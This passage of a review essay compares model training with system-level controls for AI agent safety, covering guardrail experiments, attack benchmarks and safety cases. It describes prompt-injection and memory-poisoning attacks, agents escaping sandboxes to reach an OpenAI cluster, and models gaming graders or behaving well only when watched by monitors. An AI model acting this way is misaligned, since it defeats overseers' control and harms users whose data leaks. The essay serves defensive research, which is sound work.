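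These favourable opinions come from a small group that had been given the authors' own account. Zhou and colleagues say the scores represent agreement within the panel and that the survey did not check every cell of the matrix. An expert could find the layout useful while doubting the rating for multi-path planning. A stronger test would give architects the same design problem with and without the matrix and compare the agents they produced.

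### What catalogues leave undecided

The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue also came out of a multivocal literature review. Lu and colleagues collected solutions from research and industry and arranged them as patterns for governing organisations, managing development and designing products. Each entry describes a problem and a solution, with benefits, drawbacks and known uses. The catalogue gives teams a shared vocabulary and existing safeguards to build on, and the listed drawbacks make clear that safeguards involve trade-offs.

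No published critique appears to specifically address the Data61 catalogues. The objections below come from examining the papers' methods, though the authors concede parts of several.

A solution may be common in the literature because it works, or because it is easy to describe and other authors have copied it. A known use shows that somebody adopted a pattern, but not what happened afterwards. The matrix has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues gave a strong rating where several studies had "empirically demonstrated or strongly argued" that an option improved a quality. Where studies conflicted, they followed the prevailing view, so five papers that assert a benefit could outweigh one careful experiment that failed to find it. Zhou and colleagues say that the ratings indicate the likely direction of an effect, not its size, and invite other researchers to treat them as hypotheses to test.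 That is a reasonable use, but an architect who sees a strong rating in a design review may not ask whether an experiment supports it.

An organisation can satisfy yes-or-no questions with paperwork. Xia and colleagues call their binary metrics a first step and say that evaluators should add qualitative judgements. Numerical thresholds can become a formality too. In Kang and Wang's trial, approval required a correctness score of at least 0.90, but their results list one Nova Pro agent as having passed the initial evaluation with 0.80. Although the discrepancy may be a slip in a small demonstration, it shows why somebody independent should compare the scores with the rule, even when software is supposed to enforce it.

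A long list also leaves the designer to decide what to include. The decision matrix is the group's most direct response to this problem, and it helps with choices such as which planner to use, but it is less useful for choosing safeguards. Zhou and colleagues define nine qualities, including security, robustness and responsible AI, but they do not list safety as a separate quality. Guardrails are also missing from the eleven headings under which they group what an agent does. The invoice company could use the matrix to choose a planner and a memory format and still not know whether to spend its money on a retrieval guardrail or on a person to phone suppliers. Several of the experts' suggestions concern the same difficulty. They asked for measured effects, a cost rating and advice on offsetting an option's disadvantages.

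A designer who has chosen the right safeguards still needs to know how much protection is enough. Safety engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, which identifies the ways a system could cause harm and how severe and likely each one is, and then set requirements for the controls. The metrics and pattern catalogues start instead with measures that others have used. EDDOps is closer to the engineers' approach, because its planning step ranks risks by severity and the team recommends working backwards from the final harm to set thresholds for individual tests.

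They do not carry out that calculation for the tax assistant, but a simple version is possible for the invoice agent. Suppose the company expects 50 fraudulent invoices a year, averaging $9,400 each, and can bear a yearly loss of $4,700. Without any controls it would lose $470,000, so its checks together must catch at least 99 per cent of the frauds. Catching 95 per cent would still mean losing $23,500.

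The same reasoning applies to the 5 per cent limit on harmful output in Kang and Wang's approval rule. Their agents look up employees' records, check compliance with employment rules and calculate pay. Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on how many employees rely on the answers and how seriously a harmful answer would affect them.

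## Experiments and attack analyses: what the model and the surrounding system each contribute

The clearest outside argument for the system-level position comes from computer security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, proposes that engineers treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, as operating systems already treat ordinary programs. Because a program may be faulty or malicious, a part of the operating system called a reference monitor checks the program's requests to open files or use the network against a policy. An agent's reference monitor would stand between the model and its tools and permit or reject each action. It would work the same way whether an attacker had deceived the model, the model had made a mistake or its training had given it bad aims.

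The researchers doubt that training alone can do this job, because attackers have kept getting around trained defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models. They want developers to separate instructions from data, so that a sentence in an email cannot act as a command, and to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. They also recommend information flow control, which tracks where information came from and restricts where it can go. In the invoice agent, this would label the fraudster's account number as coming from an email and keep it out of the payment tool.

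They then examined eleven attacks on commercial agents. In one, text planted in a document entered an assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant then leaked the user's later conversations. In another, a coding agent required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. The researchers matched each attack to the security principles it violated. In all eleven cases, information went somewhere it should not have, and in six the agent had more privileges than it needed.

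A retrospective analysis like this can show that known attacks share causes that security engineers have seen before, but not how many attacks the principles would prevent. The eleven attacks are in the sample because they succeeded, so the sample includes none that a model's training defeated and none that got past a system built on these principles. The matching also takes judgement. The discussion of the memory attack lists excess privilege as a cause, but the summary table does not. Some of the remedies don't exist yet. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can provably separate instructions from data inside a language model, or verify that a formal policy captures what a user meant.

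They also discuss an incident in which containment failed. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared package service to communicate between separate sandboxes and get round network restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. The researchers explain that containment was incomplete because the package service could make internet requests that the agents could not make directly. This explanation is plausible, but people could say much the same after any breach. Because the models' safeguards were also reduced, we can't tell from this incident which layer would have been enough.

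### What fixed rules can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of outside control, which they call a symbolic guardrail. This is ordinary code that accepts or rejects an action by a fixed rule. For example, it can refuse to cancel an airline ticket that does not belong to the customer.

A rule needs a clear requirement to enforce, and few benchmarks state one. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61 per cent gave the agent no safety requirements and 24 per cent gave only loose goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", a word they didn't define. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

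Hong and colleagues therefore studied three agents with narrower jobs: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. A language model wrote most of the medical policy because the medical benchmark didn't have one. The three policies contained 126 relevant requirements, and the researchers judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent. The proportion ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical one. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

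They then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. On the 50-task airline benchmark, they also compared an older model with a newer one.

| Model | Guardrails | Tasks with a violation | Tasks completed at the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0% | 70% |

The guardrails were certain to reduce violations to zero, because the researchers counted only actions that the guardrails would reject. The better model, GPT-5, cut violations by more than half without any new rules, and it raised task completion far more than the guardrails did. But it still broke at least one enforceable rule in a fifth of the tasks, even though its instructions contained every rule. When simulated users tried to make the medical assistant break a rule, it did so in 62 per cent of tasks.

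The guardrails did not make the agents less useful. The airline improvements could be due to chance, but completion rose significantly for the car assistant, from 59 to 72 per cent, and for the medical assistant, from 59 to 67 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest that rejecting an action helps the agent because the error message shows which rule it broke, so it can try something else. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* reports the same effect in a small test, in which the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with the controls and 17 without them.

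Fixed rules also depend on receiving correct facts. In the airline experiment, the ownership check compares the ticket's owner with a user number that the model fills in. A customer who persuaded the model to enter somebody else's number might still pass the check, so a deployed version should take the number from the customer's login. In a related failure in the *Bounded Autonomy* test, the agent twice changed the wrong record when it ran without the added controls. The application's own checks allowed both changes because the user had permission and the request was in the right form.

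### The same model in different frameworks

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran several models in several agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent framework is the software that gives a model its tools, files and working instructions. They built 155 attacks around "skills", packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a particular job. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in the skill or the files around it. After each run, a script checks for evidence that the agent did what the attacker wanted.

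| Model | Attacks that succeeded in Codex | Attacks that succeeded in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | Not tested |
| Opus-4.6 | Not tested | 15.5% |

Moving GLM-5.1 from Codex to Claude Code cut the attack success rate by 17 percentage points, but the same move made almost no difference for MiniMax-M2.7. This is good evidence that testing a model in one setting is not enough, since GLM-5.1 looks much worse than MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex and about the same in Claude Code. The model matters just as much here. Within Claude Code, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus-4.6 as against the other two models. Jin and colleagues did not run Opus-4.6 in Codex, so its low rate could come from the model, the framework or the fit between them.

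They also tried two defences on a subset of 60 attacks, and the results fit poorly with the view that outside controls matter more than the model. Written safety guidance, which works only if the model reads and follows it, reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in Codex from 25 to 18. For GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, 20 attacks succeeded with runtime guardrails, compared with 19 without them. The guardrails blocked eight tool calls in six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of those cases. They mainly caught openly destructive commands, but an attack can also cause damage through actions that look routine, just as a $9,400 fraud passes under a $10,000 limit.

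Both defences reduced the number of tasks the agents fully completed, from 20 to 15 with written guidance and from 20 to 17 with guardrails. The comparison between them is rough because the models and frameworks differed. Successful attacks also ranged from 25 to 29 across three undefended runs of the Codex setup, so a difference of a few cases means little.

### Blocking attacks without blocking ordinary work

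A guardrail's false alarms matter as much as its catches, because one that rejected every payment would stop all fraud but also block every legitimate payment. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its system intercepts each screen tap or tool call just before it takes effect. The system first applies fixed rules, then compares the action with a record of where information in the session came from. If the action is still doubtful, the system checks its meaning and, if necessary, sends it to a language model for a final decision.

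| Test | Attacks blocked | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cases in the project's own test suite | 95.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,220 recorded cases from an outside benchmark | 96.6% | 2.0% |
| 98 runs on an emulated Android phone | 82.5% | 3.5% |

On the outside benchmark, the researchers also had the same language model judge every action directly. It caught 347 of the 352 unsafe actions, slightly more than the 340 caught by the full system, but it wrongly stopped 99 of the 868 safe actions, against 17 for the full system. Because both conditions used the same model, this is some of the best evidence that a surrounding design can improve results. The fixed rules left 41 per cent of the actions for the model to decide, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones, so the model still caught most of the unsafe actions. The design mainly kept the model from raising false alarms about actions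 it did not need to judge.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on the job. The invoice company needed to catch 99 per cent of its 50 yearly frauds to keep its losses within $4,700. If the benchmark rates carried over, the full system would let through frauds worth about $16,000 a year. The model alone would let through about $6,700, but it would hold up 228 of every 2,000 genuine invoices, compared with 39 for the full system.

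### The case for working on the model

One model can serve thousands of systems, so when its developer makes it more reliable, every product built on it can benefit, including those whose owners never write a rule. Fixed guardrails must be specified for each application, and for a general-purpose agent it may be impossible to list the rules in advance. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on the airline benchmark shows how much a new model can contribute.

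Training can also create problems that are hard to fix from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model learns to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers in training, instead of doing what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

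The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For a version from late in training, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy 9 per cent. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so sensitivity to what the grader rewarded had grown during training.

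This also complicates system-level evaluation. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a deployed product as a kind of grader, so a model with this tendency might behave well wherever it believes a monitor is watching. If the monitor found no problems, that would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A payment rule would still stop the payment, but its designer would have to anticipate whatever else the model might try.

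Methods for correcting models are improving too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train ten failures out of small open models, including deception, hallucination and obedience to instructions hidden in data. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training can therefore reduce hallucination, which Hong and colleagues' fixed guardrail rules could not prevent.

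The agents' best methods also outperformed proposals from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. The results concern failures that benchmarks can already measure. The methods reduced those failures, but a payment system may need a guarantee that they won't occur.

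### When checks fail together

Many guardrails are themselves language models, which brings alignment back into the surrounding system. Suppose two checks each miss a proportion *p* of attacks. The proportion that both miss is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

where φ measures how strongly their failures coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same attacks. (It can also be negative, if each check tends to catch what the other misses.) For two checks that each miss 10 per cent, this gives the same range as for the invoice agent's checks, from 1 to 10 per cent.

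*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, a correlation (φ) of about 0.43. Pairing one of these judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent checks.

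A designer choosing a second check should therefore ask what it catches that the first one misses. Yang found that adding a pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. But the favourable result for rules came from tests in which no attacker was adapting to the checks, and the rules missed 52.9 per cent of a collection of actions they had not been written for.

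The overlap between judges may come partly from hard cases. Yang estimates that these account for 32 to 62 per cent of it, depending on the method. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points to another possible cause: models from different companies may share training data and design choices. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer and that the more accurate ones agree more in their errors.

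Developers who combine several alignment techniques have the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques across seven ways they can fail, and notes that layering techniques with identical weaknesses would add no protection.

### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power also look at the whole system, but they ask for more than a list of controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as the process of justifying a claim that harmful failures will not occur or will be very rare, for instance no more than one in a million uses. Testing alone would require about three million representative trials without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence.

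They recommend trusting the AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. For example, an AI-controlled drone can have a conventional navigation system that takes over if it leaves a permitted area. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. The invoice agent has both kinds of guard. One is a simple list of approved accounts, and the other is a machine-learning model that decides whether a supplier's email is genuine.

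This distinction is more useful than Xia and colleagues' ranking of guardrails outside the model above those inside it. A language model that reviews another model's plan is outside that model, but engineers cannot verify it any more easily. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against multiplying failure rates, because no one can feasibly confirm that two complex components fail independently enough for strong assurance. They still see a use for less certain layers. Nuclear plants have a control system and a limitation system in front of the crude but dependable emergency shutdown, so the shutdown rarely has to act. A well-trained model could similarly reduce the number of payments that the company's staff have to check by phone.

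*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) sets out how to write the justification down as a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The paper's safety case has separate but connected arguments about ethics, the whole system and the AI model. A general-purpose model gets its own argument, with evidence from capability tests and from people who try to make it misbehave. A whole-system view can therefore still value work on the model.

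The system argument begins with hazards. In one example, a satellite detects wildfires. The emergency services might miss a fire, so the system must identify 95 per cent of the active fires it photographs. They might also go to a fire that does not exist, so false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. Each number has a stated reason that a critic can dispute. The Data61 group's published case studies do not include a complete argument from a hazard to a measured result.

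Hazard analysis can produce more requirements than anyone can use. When Hong and colleagues applied an automated version to the medical records assistant, it generated 5,138 candidate requirements, of which they sampled 4 per cent. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that safety cases can turn into paperwork. The Data61 catalogues share this weakness.

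### Disagreements and divisions of labour

Part of the apparent dispute arises because model training and system-level controls address different problems. The security researchers exclude hallucination, sycophancy and deception within models from their proposal, and they accept that more robust models make the defenders' job easier. A company would want both training that makes a model less likely to invent a supplier's bank details and a rule that prevents payment to unapproved accounts.

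The camps disagree about how much a safety argument may rely on the model's good behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that security must never depend on that alone. This standard is realistic when the harm is a forbidden action, such as an unapproved payment, but much harder to meet when the harm is in the content of an answer, such as bad tax advice, because no simple rule can recognise it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for intermediate positions, in which the argument relies partly on the model and on the guards for the rest.

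They also disagree about whether outside controls can hold as models become more capable. The security researchers reply that people can inspect an explicit policy, check it against a specification and tighten it without undoing earlier restrictions. These are real advantages of the policy itself, but at OpenAI the agents exploited the software that was supposed to enforce it. If a model looks for such gaps, its developers have reason to work on its aims as well as its sandbox.

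Even people who favour system-level controls disagree about using language models as guards. The security researchers reject a language model as the reference monitor because its decisions are unpredictable and attackers can manipulate it. OpenAgentFlow relies on a language model for the final decision on nearly all the unsafe actions in its outside benchmark. Yang's measurements support combining a model with fixed rules, at least until an attacker learns the rules.
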